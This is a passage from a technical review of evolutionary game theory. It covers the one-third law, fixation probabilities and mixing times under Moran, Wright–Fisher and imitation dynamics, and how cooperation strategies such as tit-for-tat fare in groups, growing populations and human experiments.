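This share does not depend on the one-third law. A strategy with an invasion barrier between one third and one half is the more common of the two, even though its fixation probability is below 1/N.

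With three strategies, the mutation rate can also change which ones selection favors. In the example with always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, very weak selection and rare mutation give tit-for-tat a share above one third. In a very large population with μ far above 1/N, drift is too weak to move the population far from an equal mix of the three, so selection depends on how well each strategy does against that mix. Always-defect earns 24.7, tit-for-tat 22.2 and always-cooperate 20. Tit-for-tat is just below the average of 22.3, so its share is slightly below one third. Its advantage under rare mutation comes from populations made up mostly of tit-for-tat players, which frequent mutation prevents from forming.

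### How long until the long-run shares apply

A long-run share describes a population only after the effect of its starting composition has faded. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, measure how long this takes with the mixing time, a standard quantity for random processes. At each moment, the population has some probability of containing each possible number of A players. The distance between these probabilities and their long-run values is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 when they agree and at most 1. The mixing time is how long this distance takes to fall to a chosen value, here 1/4.

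They use an imitation process closely related to the Moran process, with 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 1/101. Without selection, this rate makes every number of A players equally likely in the long run, so any departure from a flat distribution is due to the game.

In one game, the payoffs are a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, so each strategy does best against the other. Stronger selection concentrates the long-run distribution around an even split and moves the population there faster, so the mixing time falls. Without mutation, the same selection toward an even split would make the fixation time grow exponentially with N.

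With a = d = 2 and b = c = 1, each strategy does best against itself, and the effects of selection are reversed. Selection drives the population quickly to one end, which shortens fixation times. But the long-run distribution has a peak at each end, and a population must cross the middle against selection to get from one to the other, so the mixing time rises with β.

A population that starts at one end of this symmetric game soon settles around the peak there. The distance between its probability distribution and the long-run distribution is then about 1/2, since half of the long-run probability lies at the other end. This distance shrinks as exp(−Et)/2, where E measures how fast probability flows across the middle, so it reaches 1/4 after (ln 2)/E. Black and colleagues calculate E with the WKB approximation, the method that gave the lifetime of a mixture in the Snowdrift game, and find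 that it shrinks exponentially with N. Their results agree well with numerical solutions for populations of up to 200, except the smallest ones. The method fails if the peaks lie too close to the ends.

*Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* derives similar switching times for the Moran process itself, and finds that the long-run distribution can be skewed toward one type where the infinite-population model is symmetric.

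When tit-for-tat and always-defect are the only two strategies, each is the best reply to itself, so the game belongs to the slow group. The game is also slow with always-cooperate added, because each stage of its cycle has to wait for a successful mutant. Tit-for-tat's long-run share of 58 percent is an average over many cycles of about 24,000 generations each. A real population observed for a few hundred generations would most likely show a single strategy, which would depend on the population's history. Even in the donation game at β = 0.01, with one mutation in 10,000 births, a population that starts with only cooperators needs about 5,000 generations to come within 1/4 of the long-run distribution.

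### Three or more types at once

When mutation isn't rare, or when a population starts as a mixture, three or more types compete at the same time. The exact formula for the fixation probability no longer applies, because it assumes the population can be described by the count of a single type, which changes by at most one per step. With three types, the population's state is a point on a triangular grid, and each step can go in six directions.

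Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies*, show that the fixation probabilities are the unique solution of a system of linear equations. With three types, the system has one unknown for each state in which all three are present, so a population of 100 gives 4,851 unknowns. The paper also derives upper and lower bounds by comparing the process with simpler two-type processes. The bounds work well near a uniform state whose strategy is the strict best reply to itself, and less well near one that selection pushes populations away from. Ferreira and Neves apply the bounds to a three-strategy cooperation game and argue that in large populations, cooperators take over with a probability close to 1 from a wide range of starting mixtures.

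The three-strategy case is far from fully classified. Two strategies allow only the eight scenarios described earlier, but with three, the replicator equation alone has 47 different patterns, and Ferreira and Neves analyzed one of them.

Weak selection again makes the problem manageable. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, start from the neutral result, in which a type's fixation probability equals its initial share x, and add a correction proportional to the strength of selection. If fitness is a polynomial in the shares, as it is in any game with fixed payoffs, the correction is also a polynomial and can be found by matching coefficients. With three strategies and ordinary payoffs, there are at most nine coefficients for each strategy, whatever the population size. The method treats shares as continuous,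 so it assumes a large population.

For types with constant fitness 1 + s, the answer is short. A type with initial share x has fixation probability

x + (Nx/2)(s − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of s over the initial population. Selection favors every type that is fitter than this average, however many types there are. Suppose that four types each start with a quarter of a population of 100, with s equal to 0, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.01. The average is −0.0025, so the type with s = 0 has a 28.1 percent chance of taking over, above its neutral 25. It would have less than an even chance against the fittest type alone, but the two weaker ones raise its prospects. Braga and colleagues checked the formula with 100,000 simulated runs for each setting and found that it remained accurate somewhat beyond the range where selection is formally weak.

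In another of their examples, types 1 and 2 raise each other's fitness, while type 3 has a constant advantage s₃. They compare type 1's fixation probability with its value in a control population, where an inert type takes the place of type 2. If the two types help each other equally, with strength s, the difference is

N·s·x₁x₂(1 − 2x₁)/6

A helpful partner therefore raises type 1's chances if type 1 starts with less than half of the population and lowers them if it starts with more. This happens because the partner is also a competitor. The more common type 1 is, the more it helps type 2, and once type 3 is nearly gone, the two compete with each other. Comparing the types in pairs would not reveal this, because type 1 benefits against type 3 only while type 2 is present.

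Braga and colleagues propose measuring the difference in microbes by starting both kinds of population from the same mixture, but warn that this would take many populations. With N = 100, s = 0.01 and an initial share of 30 percent for each of the two partners, the difference is 0.6 percentage points. Detecting it at two standard errors would take more than 40,000 populations of each kind.

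## The one-third law under other assumptions

Tit-for-tat against always-defect is a convenient test of the one-third law because its invasion barrier, 1/(2n − 3), depends on the average number of rounds, n. Under the assumptions used so far, weak selection in a large population favors tit-for-tat replacing always-defect if n is greater than three. A different update rule, order of limits, group size or population history can change that threshold or remove it.

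### Copying instead of reproducing

In the Fermi process introduced earlier, an individual copies another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), where x is how much more the other earns. The number of A players is then exp(β × A's payoff lead) times as likely to rise as to fall, exactly as in the Moran process with the exponential fitness rule. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, point out that the two processes therefore have the same fixation probabilities at every β.

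The probability of copying can also be any smooth function g(βx) of the payoff difference x that never falls as x rises and is above zero when payoffs are equal. To first order in β, this multiplies β in the fixation probability already derived by 2g′(0)/g(0). This factor is 1 for the Fermi process and larger when people rarely copy someone equally successful. For example, if the Fermi curve is shifted so that they do so 12 percent of the time instead of 50, the factor is 1.76. With ten rounds, N = 100 and β = 0.001, tit-for-tat's fixation probability is then about 1.40 times the neutral value instead of 1.23. The factor cannot change the sign of the effect, so the threshold is still three rounds.

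The same holds for the Moran process with any smooth fitness rule, where the factor is the slope of the fitness function at β = 0. Any two copying rules that agree to first order also agree to second order, but Moran processes with different fitness rules generally differ at second order because their second-order term depends on the payoffs themselves as well as on the differences between them.

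### Two rules that break the law

The derivation of the one-third law requires the odds of a rise to change in proportion to the payoff lead when the lead is small. Wu and colleagues constructed two processes in which this first-order response is zero.

In the first, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + exp(−β³x³)). This curve is flat around x = 0, so individuals hardly react to small payoff differences but react strongly to large ones. The odds of a rise are now exp(β³ × lead³), and the direction of selection depends on the average of the cubed lead over an invasion attempt. The figure of one third depended on the lead being a straight line in A's share, but the cube of the lead is a curve. In a large population, averaging (x − x*)³ with the weight 2(1 − x) used earlier gives the condition

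1 − 5x* + 10x*² − 10x*³ > 0

which holds for barriers below about 0.377. Tit-for-tat then needs only about 2.83 rounds. The high leads that it earns once it is common count for more after cubing, and this outweighs its small early losses.

In the second process, the fitness of an individual with payoff π is 1 + β³π³, so the cubes of the payoffs matter. Tit-for-tat then needs about 2.54 rounds, which corresponds to a barrier of 0.48. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the payoff differences unchanged but raises the requirement to about 2.8 rounds, so no fixed share of A players can replace one third in this process.

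Both exceptions require the curve's slope at zero to be exactly zero. With even a slight slope, the first-order term returns and the law holds once β is small enough. But β may have to be extremely small, so the cubic condition could be the better guide at realistic selection intensities when people overlook small differences in success.

Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, add a third way to change the result. They let fitness, or the probability of copying, be any function whose first-order response to β is a × payoff + b, where a and b are constants. The law keeps its form if a is positive and reverses if a is negative. The reversal is not very informative, because a negative a means that individuals with higher payoffs reproduce less.

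### Replacing a whole generation

The one-third law also holds in the Wright–Fisher model, although the exact formula for fixation probabilities doesn't apply there because the model replaces the whole population at once. Each member of the new generation gets a parent at random, with fitter individuals more likely to be chosen.

Payoffs affect fixation twice as much in the Wright–Fisher model as in the Moran process. Over one generation, selection shifts the share of A players equally far in both, but drift produces half as much variance in the Wright–Fisher model. A mutant with a small constant advantage s has a fixation probability of about 2s in a large Wright–Fisher population and about s in a large Moran population. For tit-for-tat with ten rounds, N = 100 and β = 0.001, N·ρ is 1.23 in the Moran process and about 1.45 in the Wright–Fisher model.

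Lessard and Ladret (2007), in *The probability of fixation of a single mutant*, found the general condition behind these cases. The law holds for every process whose family trees follow Kingman's coalescent in a large population. A coalescent traces the ancestry of a few living individuals backward until their lines meet in common ancestors. In Kingman's version, lines merge only two at a time, and every pair is equally likely to merge next. Family trees take this form when no single parent produces a sizable fraction of a generation. *On selection in finite populations* (2018) notes that almost all results on evolutionary stability in finite populations had come from either the Moran or the Wright–Fisher process, with Lessard and Ladret's analysis as an exception.

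In the family-tree proof described earlier, the line of the A player's partner has merged with the A player's line, the B player's line or neither. These three cases are equally common because lines merge in pairs.

Now suppose that a few parents occasionally have enormous families, so that all three lines can merge in one generation. Such an event puts the A player and the B player in the same family, which removes it from the count. It also cuts short the time in which the partner could have merged with the A player alone. If p is the rate at which any given pair merges without the third line, and q the rate at which all three merge at once, the deciding share falls from one third to

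p/(3p + q)

provided that selection still changes A's share in the usual way. When p and q are equal, the share is one quarter, and tit-for-tat needs 3.5 rounds instead of 3. A population with very uneven family sizes is thus a harder place for a reciprocator to get started.

### Birth first or death first

In the Moran process used so far, selection acts on who reproduces, and the offspring then replaces a random individual. Alternatively, a random individual dies first and the others compete to fill the vacancy. The order can decide whether cooperation spreads on a network, but it barely matters in a well-mixed population. The dead individual can't compete for its own place, and to first order this multiplies β by (N − 2)/(N − 1). With 100 individuals, selection is about 1 percent weaker. With two, it vanishes because the survivor fills the vacancy whatever its payoff.

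In *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) let each step choose at random, with a fixed probability, whether birth or death comes first. They study mutants with constant fitness on networks, without a game, but their results bear on the neutral benchmark of 1/N. For example, a neutral mutant at one position in a particular five-individual network takes over with probability 6/31 if birth always comes first, 1/6 if death always comes first, and exactly 1/5 if the two orders are equally likely. They prove that an even mixture gives neutral mutants a fixation probability of 1/N from every position on every connected network. In a well-mixed population, either order or any mixture of the two gives 1/N.

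### When individuals don't copy one another

All of these processes spread strategies from one individual to another, but people can also change strategy by thinking about their own situation. Under introspection dynamics, a player compares its payoff with what the other strategy would have earned against the same partners. Under aspiration dynamics, it compares its payoff with the level it hopes for.

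Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, compare these two rules with the Moran process and Fermi copying in well-mixed populations whose members differ, for example in how much they can contribute to a public good. They prove that in games where defectors outperform cooperators, the long-run probability of cooperation has an upper limit under the Moran process and Fermi copying, and show that both inward-looking rules can exceed it. One reason is that a strategy that works well for a rich player may not work for a poor player who copies it.

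The one-third law has no counterpart under introspection, even among identical players. A population of defectors can produce a tit-for-tat player at any time without a mutation, so no type ever takes over for good and there is no fixation probability. There is still a long-run share. When selection is weak, each player's partners are about equally likely to use either strategy, so A is more common than B if

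a + b > c + d

For tit-for-tat, this means more than 2.5 rounds. The corresponding condition in the Moran process includes a correction for small populations, because a cooperator's help raises the fitness of its competitors. Introspection requires no correction, because each player compares only its own payoffs.

### Which limit comes first

The one-third law assumes that β goes to zero before the population grows. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, compare this order with the reverse. They begin with a mutant that has a constant fitness advantage s. If s goes to zero first, the fixation probability is about 1/N + s/2, so the mutant succeeds mostly by luck and its advantage adds a little. If the population grows first, 1/N becomes negligible and the fixation probability is about s, with luck mattering only while the mutant's type is rare.

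For games, the two orders also give different conditions. A lone A player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over when

- β goes to zero first: a + 2b > c + 2d
- the population grows first: b > d and a + b ≥ c + d

with some further borderline cases when two sides are equal. The second set requires A to do better than the residents while it is still rare. Tit-for-tat never does, so it fails however many rounds there are. Sample and Allen conclude that the one-third law belongs to the first order only. The condition for a lone A player to be more likely to take over than a lone B player, a + b > c + d, is the same in both.

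Sample and Allen also checked earlier results for populations that grow while the payoffs stay fixed. They confirmed Antal and Scheuring's finding that a mutant in a coexistence game often has a fixation probability near 1 − d/b. In the borderline case where both types are equally hard to lose, however, Antal and Scheuring had introduced an error by approximating a sum with an integral. For one such game, their formula gives a fixation probability of 13.2 percent, and the corrected formula gives 16.7 percent.

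Real populations have a definite N and a definite β, so neither limit describes them exactly. What matters is the product Nβ. In a large population with small β, tit-for-tat's chance relative to a neutral mutant's is

N·ρ ≈ 1 / ∫ exp(−Nβ·Λ(x)) dx

where x runs from 0 to 1 and Λ(x) is tit-for-tat's payoff lead added up from share 0 to share x. With ten rounds Λ(x) = 8.5x² − x, and with four rounds it is 2.5x² − x.

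| Nβ | N·ρ, ten rounds | N·ρ, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.68 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 4.98 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 2.79 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.0004 |
| 200 | 0.06 | below 0.0000001 |

The two orders of limits correspond to the two ends of this table. If β goes to zero first, Nβ goes to zero and N·ρ approaches 1 from above. If N goes to infinity first, Nβ goes to infinity and N·ρ approaches 0. Between these limits, selection favors tit-for-tat up to an Nβ of about 95 with ten rounds and about 12 with four. With ten rounds, the one-third law therefore gives the right answer far beyond the range of Nβ in which its first-order derivation is accurate. With four rounds, where the barrier is closer to one third, it fails at a much smaller Nβ.

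In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, Chalub and Souza (2026) distinguish three cases by letting β shrink like 1/N^α. If α is above 1, Nβ goes to zero as N grows and chance dominates. If α is 1, drift and selection stay in balance, as in any single row of the table. If α is between 0 and 1, selection weakens but Nβ still grows, and the replicator equation describes the large population.

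Even in this last regime, they find that the finite and infinite models can disagree about mixtures. They call the two models compatible if the long-run fate of a finite population depends on its starting point in the same way as the outcome of the replicator equation does. Tit-for-tat against always-defect meets this condition, since the fixation probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 around the barrier. Most Snowdrift games do not. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with both types stays mixed. A large finite population almost always loses the type that is rarer in the mixture (see the Snowdrift section), so the fixation probability from the mixture is nearly the same as from a uniform population of the common type. Only when the mixture is even, so that neither type is easier to lose, does the fixation probability differ clearly from that of both uniform populations.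 This comparison ignores time, however, and the mixture may last for millions of generations before one type is lost.

### Nearly identical strategies

Selection can also be weak because the mutant hardly differs from the residents, even if the game strongly affects fitness. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) calls this δ-weak selection, to distinguish it from weak selection due to a small β.

To see what it does to the one-third law, suppose that residents play tit-for-tat in a fraction p of their matches and always-defect in the rest, while a mutant plays tit-for-tat in a fraction p + δ. In a large population under weak selection, a mutant's partner is another mutant one third of the time, averaged over an invasion attempt. That partner therefore plays tit-for-tat with probability p + δ/3. More tit-for-tat pays if this probability is above the barrier, so the mutant is more likely than a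 neutral one to take over if

p + δ/3 > x*

When a full tit-for-tat mutant appears among defectors, p is 0 and δ is 1, and the condition becomes the one-third law. When δ is tiny, the condition is p > x*, the same as in an infinite population. With ten rounds and a barrier of 1/17, mutants that play tit-for-tat slightly more often than the residents do well only if the residents already play it in more than about 6 percent of their matches. Among pure defectors, a mutant has to play tit-for-tat in at least 18 percent of its matches. The one-third law thus describes a single large change in behavior. If behavior can change only in small steps, selection opposes each of the first steps away from defection.

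### Does the ranking survive stronger selection?

For tit-for-tat and always-defect, stronger selection can reverse the result of one test but not the other. In a large population, N·ρ drops below 1 once selection is strong enough. With the exponential rule, this happens at most once as β rises, because the exact formula makes 1/ρ a sum of exponentials in β, which can fall and then rise but cannot fall again. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* reports that the fixation probability has at most one maximum or minimum as selection intensity varies.

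When mutation is rare, the ranking of strategies by long-run abundance is more robust. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* reports that in two-player games with two strategies, this ranking is the same at every β under any copying rule in which more successful individuals are more likely to be copied. A's payoff lead over B changes linearly with the number of A players, so its values at i and N − i always add up to twice its value at N/2. If the value at N/2 is positive, the value with the larger magnitude in each pair favors A, and a steeper or flatter copying rule can't reverse that. In the Moran process with the linear fitness rule and negative payoffs, however, the ranking can change when β is close to its maximum.

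When three individuals play together, one strategy's payoff lead over the other can vary nonlinearly with the number of individuals using it. Different pairs of counts may then favor different strategies, so the shape of the copying rule matters. For one three-player game, the paper finds that the ranking of the strategies never changes with selection strength β under the Fermi rule but does change under a rule based on the error function, although the two curves look almost alike. Under the Fermi rule, the ranking depends on the sum of the leads at all counts, and β only multiplies that sum. Under other rules, the relative weight of large and small leads changes as β grows.

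With three strategies, rankings can change with selection strength even in two-player games. In the last section's game between always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, with N = 100, always-defect is the most common strategy when selection is very weak, tit-for-tat is at β = 0.01, and always-defect is again at β = 0.1. Checking only the two extremes would miss the range in which cooperation prevails. The paper proves that, under a wide class of copying rules, for any β and a sufficiently large population there is a three-strategy game whose ranking is the same in the weak and strong limits but different at that β.

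Games in which the ranking of strategies changes with the strength of selection are common. The paper draws payoffs at random and finds at least one change of ranking in about a quarter of three-strategy games. The proportion rises quickly with the number of strategies, until a change is almost certain. Random payoffs are not a sample of the games that animals or people play, so the quarter is only a rough guide to how often rankings change in those games. The ranking also changes in a well-known public goods game with cooperators, defectors, and cooperators who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. The punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors overtake them at moderate selection.

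The changes happen because pairwise contests affect the outcome differently under weak and strong selection. Under weak selection, a strategy's abundance depends on the sum of its advantages over all the others, so a large advantage over one rival can make up for a loss to another. Under strong selection, the population almost always moves toward the winner of each pairwise contest, however narrow the win.

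### Groups of more than two

Many cooperative tasks involve groups. In an m-player game, m individuals drawn at random from a large population play together. An A player receives a_j and a B player receives b_j when j of the other m − 1 members play A. With two players, a₁ = a, a₀ = b, b₁ = c and b₀ = d.

The derivation of the one-third law carries over. If the population contains a share x of A players, the chance that exactly j of the m − 1 partners play A is the binomial probability C(m − 1, j)·x^j·(1 − x)^(m − 1 − j). Over an invasion attempt under weak selection, each share x has the weight 2(1 − x). Multiplying the two and integrating over x gives

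2(m − j) / [m(m + 1)]

as the average chance of having j partners who play A. The chance falls in equal steps as j rises, from 2/(m + 1) for no such partners to 2/[m(m + 1)] when all of them play A. A lone A player is therefore more likely than a neutral mutant to take over if

Σ (m − j)(a_j − b_j) > 0

where j runs from 0 to m − 1. For pairs the weights are 2 and 1, which gives a + 2b > c + 2d. *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One‐Third Law of Evolution* (2011) shows that the condition for groups is the same for all models in the domain of Kingman's coalescent in which, without selection, all individuals have the same prospects.

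*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* points out that with more than two players, the condition no longer depends only on the frequency at which the two strategies do equally well. The payoff difference between the strategies is a curve that can cross zero several times, and one game can meet the condition while another with the same unstable equilibrium does not.

In the linear public goods game, each cooperator pays K into a common pot, a multiplier F increases the total, and all m members share the result equally. A cooperator gets back FK/m of its own contribution, so

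a_j − b_j = K(F/m − 1)

for every j. All the terms in the sum have the same sign, and the condition reduces to F > m. But whenever F is below m, contributing costs an individual more than it gets back, and this is exactly what makes the game a social dilemma. A lone cooperator in such a game is therefore always less likely than a neutral mutant to take over. In a finite population the requirement is slightly stricter, because a contribution also helps the contributor's competitors:

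F > m(N − 1)/(N − m)

For groups of five in a population of 100, the multiplier must exceed 5.21 for selection to favor contributing. Between 5 and 5.21, contributing raises an individual's own payoff, but selection still opposes it. If one group contains the whole population, no multiplier is enough. However, *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2026) finds that under weak selection, public goods games can support cooperation on almost all networks.

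Repetition helps in groups as it does in pairs. Let a reciprocator contribute in the first round and afterward only if everyone else contributed in the round before. One defector in the group is then enough to end cooperation after the first round. Over n rounds, a reciprocator loses K(1 − F/m) to the defector it could have been, unless all its partners are reciprocators too, in which case it gains a further (n − 1)(F − 1)K from the later rounds. Putting these payoffs into the sum gives

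(n − 1)(F − 1) > (m + 1)(m − F)/2

When the two sides are equal, the invasion barrier is [2/(m(m + 1))]^(1/(m − 1)), which depends only on the group size m. The table shows this barrier and the average number of rounds that reciprocators need in a large population.

| Group size m | Highest barrier that selection can overcome | Rounds needed, F = 1.6 | Rounds needed, F = 0.8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
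| 5 | 0.51 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 78 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 323 | 3.8 |

In groups of ten, weak selection can favor a lone reciprocator even if reciprocators do worse than defectors until they make up 60 percent of the population. Their losses below that threshold are small and constant, while their gains above it are very large because they come from long games in fully cooperative groups.

Cooperation in large groups still isn't easy. With a fixed multiplier, the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the group size, because groups without defectors become rare. The number of rounds stays low only if the multiplier grows with the group, so that each member gets back most of what it contributes. The strategy is also the strictest of its kind, and the calculation would be different for one that tolerated a few defectors.

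### Populations that grow or fluctuate

The Moran process keeps N constant. In *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016) simulated populations that start with 100 individuals and grow as N = 100·t^γ. Individuals copy one another by the Fermi rule, and new individuals are added at the same rate per head for both types, so growth itself favors neither.

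In a game where each strategy does best against itself, the one-third law can be stated in terms of β. In a population of constant size, a small increase in β from zero raises a lone mutant's fixation probability if the barrier is below one third and lowers it otherwise. In simulations with γ = 0.5 and a million runs per setting, the probability could rise with β even when the barrier was one third or higher.

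The family-tree argument explains this result and gives an estimate of how far the threshold moves. Drift weakens as the population grows, so the late stages take up much more of a takeover. By then, the lines of the three individuals have had long enough for one merger, and the A player's partner is almost always related to either the A player or the B player. If it were always related to one of them, it would play A half the time. For γ = 0.5 and 100 initial individuals, weighting each moment by the time the population spends there gives a deciding share of about 0.44 to first order in β. Tit-for-tat then needs about 2.6 rounds instead of 3. This estimate holds only when β is well below one in 5,000, because the population typically grows to several thousand before one type takes over.

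Shrinking populations instead give more weight to the early stages, when the partner is less likely to be a relative of the A player, so the deciding share falls below one third. If the population size fluctuates quickly compared with the time a takeover takes, the fluctuations average out and the share is again one third.

Ashcroft and colleagues found that when selection is not extremely weak and the barrier is 0.2, a mutant does best at intermediate growth rates. If the population grows slowly, it behaves like one of constant size. If it grows moderately, chance can carry some mutant types past the barrier while the population is small, and selection then keeps them from drifting back. If it grows too fast, selection takes hold before the mutants have time to pass the barrier, and nearly all disappear.

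Growth also changes the outcome of games in which the two strategies coexist. A population of constant size eventually loses one of them, but in simulations with a stable mixture of 80 percent mutants and β = 0.1, some fast-growing populations never lost either. The fluctuations around the mixture shrink as the population grows, so a loss becomes less likely with each generation, and the total probability of a loss can stay below 1.

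Microbes often live through alternating periods of plenty and scarcity. In *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments*, Mobilia (2026) models two strains in an environment whose capacity switches at random among several levels. In one setting, the levels are 50, 250 and 450 cells, all equally common, and one strain grows 2 percent more slowly than the other. If the strains start in equal numbers, the Moran process with constant fitness gives the slower strain a 38 percent chance of taking over in a population of 50, 7 percent in one of 250 and 1 percent in one of 450. When the environment changes so slowly that one strain takes over before the first switch, the slower strain's chance is the average of the three, 15 percent, which is about twice its chance in a constant population of 250, the average size.

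The faster strain's advantage doesn't depend on how common it is, so this model has no invasion barrier and isn't a test of the one-third law. It does show that average population size can be a poor measure of the strength of drift, because rare periods of scarcity strengthen drift much more than periods of plenty weaken it.

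## How strong selection is in people and microbes

Weak selection became a standard assumption partly because it simplifies many calculations (Couto, Santos and Hilbe 2025, *Evolution of noisy learning in games*). Two other arguments for it concern real populations.

Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most evolutionary change in DNA is due to the drift of neutral mutations. Tomoko Ohta extended this to nearly neutral mutations, most of them slightly harmful. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* summarizes Ohta's theory as a balance between drift and the selection coefficient s, a mutation's effect on fitness. Weak selection depends on the same balance, with β times the payoff difference in place of s. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 has an Ns (population size times s) of 0.1 and is nearly neutral.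 In a population of a million, its Ns is 10 and selection nearly always removes it.

Ohta's theory makes weak selection plausible for a typical mutation, but a gene that makes its carrier give up some of its own fitness to help others may not be typical.

The second defense is Traulsen and colleagues' argument that any one game is only a small part of what determines fitness. If a game changes fitness by 1 percent, the product of N and the fitness difference is 0.16 in a group of 16 and 100 in a population of 10,000, so the argument works much better for small groups.

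### Measuring β in 400 students

When strategies spread by imitation, β measures how strongly people respond to one another's success. To estimate it for *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 biology students play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Each of the 25 groups filled a virtual four-by-four grid, one student per position, with opposite edges joined so everyone had four neighbors. In each of 25 rounds, players made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all four neighbors, then saw what each neighbor had done and earned.

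For each neighbor, a player got 30 cents if both cooperated, 10 if both defected, 40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. This is the donation game with a cost of 10 cents and a benefit of 30 cents, with 10 cents added to every payoff.

Players kept the same neighbors in 15 groups and moved to new positions each round in the other 10. Cooperation started at about 70 percent in both treatments and then tended to decline, with no significant difference between them. A well-mixed model is therefore a reasonable first approximation.

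The researchers then compared how often players switched strategy with how much more or less the best-earning neighbor with the other strategy had made. Fitting the Fermi curve gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with earnings in euros. On this curve, a player switches 50 percent of the time if the neighbor earned the same, 62 percent if the neighbor earned 40 cents more and 77 percent if the neighbor earned a euro more. Using the neighbors' average earnings instead of the best gave nearly the same β, 1.15.

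β alone can't show whether this is weak selection, because its value depends on the unit of earnings and would be 0.012 if earnings were in cents. In a well-mixed group of 16, a cooperator earns 12 cents less per partner than a defector (K + G/15), or 48 cents less per round with four partners. Multiplying this difference in dollars by N and β gives 16 × 1.2 × 0.48 = 9.2, or between 7 and 11 within the error of the estimate. Weak selection requires a value well below 1. By the rule of thumb from Cremer and colleagues, drift would dominate only in groups of up to about four.

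### Frequent exploration

The students also changed strategy without any example to copy. When a player and all four neighbors had made the same choice, cooperators switched to defection 28 percent of the time (in only 45 cases) and defectors switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time (in 1,400 cases). At these rates, a group of 16 would make about four spontaneous changes per round.

A mutation rate of one quarter is far too high for the rare-mutation method. Without selection, a new type in a Moran process with 16 individuals takes an average of 53 steps to die out or take over, and about 13 more mutants would appear in that time.

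The table shows how well the approximations from earlier sections work for a Moran process with 16 individuals, β = 1.2 and a payoff gap of 48 cents.

| Quantity | Approximation | Its value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| N·ρ for a lone cooperator, no mutation | First order in β | −3.3 | 0.001 |
| Cooperators' long-run share, mutation rate 1/4 | Rare mutation | 0.02% | 39% |
| Cooperators' long-run share, mutation rate 1/4 | First order in β, any mutation rate | 37% | 39% |

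The first-order formula for the fixation probability gives an impossible negative value, and the rare-mutation method is wrong by a factor of about 2,000. The first-order formula for the long-run share is nearly right, even though selection is not weak by the usual test. When mutation is this frequent, the population never drifts far enough toward one strategy for small advantages to accumulate. The distance of the share from one half then depends on the ratio of β to the mutation rate, and hardly at all on population size.

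Fixation probabilities have little meaning in such a group anyway, since it consists of a single strategy only 0.3 percent of the time.

The students explored less as the game went on. Copying the most successful neighbor could not explain 38 percent of their choices at the start, and this fraction fell by about 4 percent per round. According to the fitted curve, it was 15 percent in the last round, still far too high for the rare-mutation method. Their behavior was also still changing when the experiment ended, so a long-run share may not describe it.

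### Do people copy success?

Cooperators and defectors seem to differ in how readily they switch strategies, which a single Fermi curve can't show. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, the curves implied that at equal earnings a cooperator would switch to defection 53 percent of the time, but a defector would switch to cooperation only 31 percent of the time. If people copy in this way, cooperation declines even when payoffs don't matter, and the neutral benchmark of 1/N no longer applies. The models in earlier sections can include this constant bias, but changing β alone doesn't produce it.

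The students also tended to do what was common. They were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbors had cooperated, which is when defecting yields its highest payoff, but even then fewer than half of them cooperated.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalyzed the individual decisions in the same experiment. They concluded that players updated their strategies consistently in the two treatments and that this way of updating doesn't promote cooperation in social networks.

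In a later experiment, *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) compared two versions of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, only one of which showed players what the others had earned. Cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the versions, but players who could see earnings did imitate co-players who had earned more. Individuals can therefore copy success with little effect on how much the group cooperates or earns.

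*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* (2021) provides similar evidence. Its participants copied successful others, but this had a small effect on cooperation compared with their general willingness to cooperate. In a simulation, however, selection could reduce that willingness, so a small effect within one experiment may still matter over a longer time.

Exploration may not be random either. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) argues that models that treat exploration as noise or mutation fail to explain experiments in which people explore asymmetrically and are influenced by their surroundings. In its model, people explore according to the payoffs they expect, which promotes cooperation under suitable conditions. The earlier result that the pattern of mutations can matter as much as the payoffs therefore matters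 in practice for people, and a single measured rate of spontaneous change is not enough to predict how much they will cooperate.

### Would evolution make people more sensitive to payoffs?

Couto and colleagues treat β as a trait that evolves. In their model, pairs of players learn by introspection, each with its own β, and players whose β earns them more have more offspring. The researchers prove that, except in degenerate games, a population starting at β = 0 always evolves a higher β at first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, β often keeps rising without limit, because the more sensitive learner defects more often and earns more.

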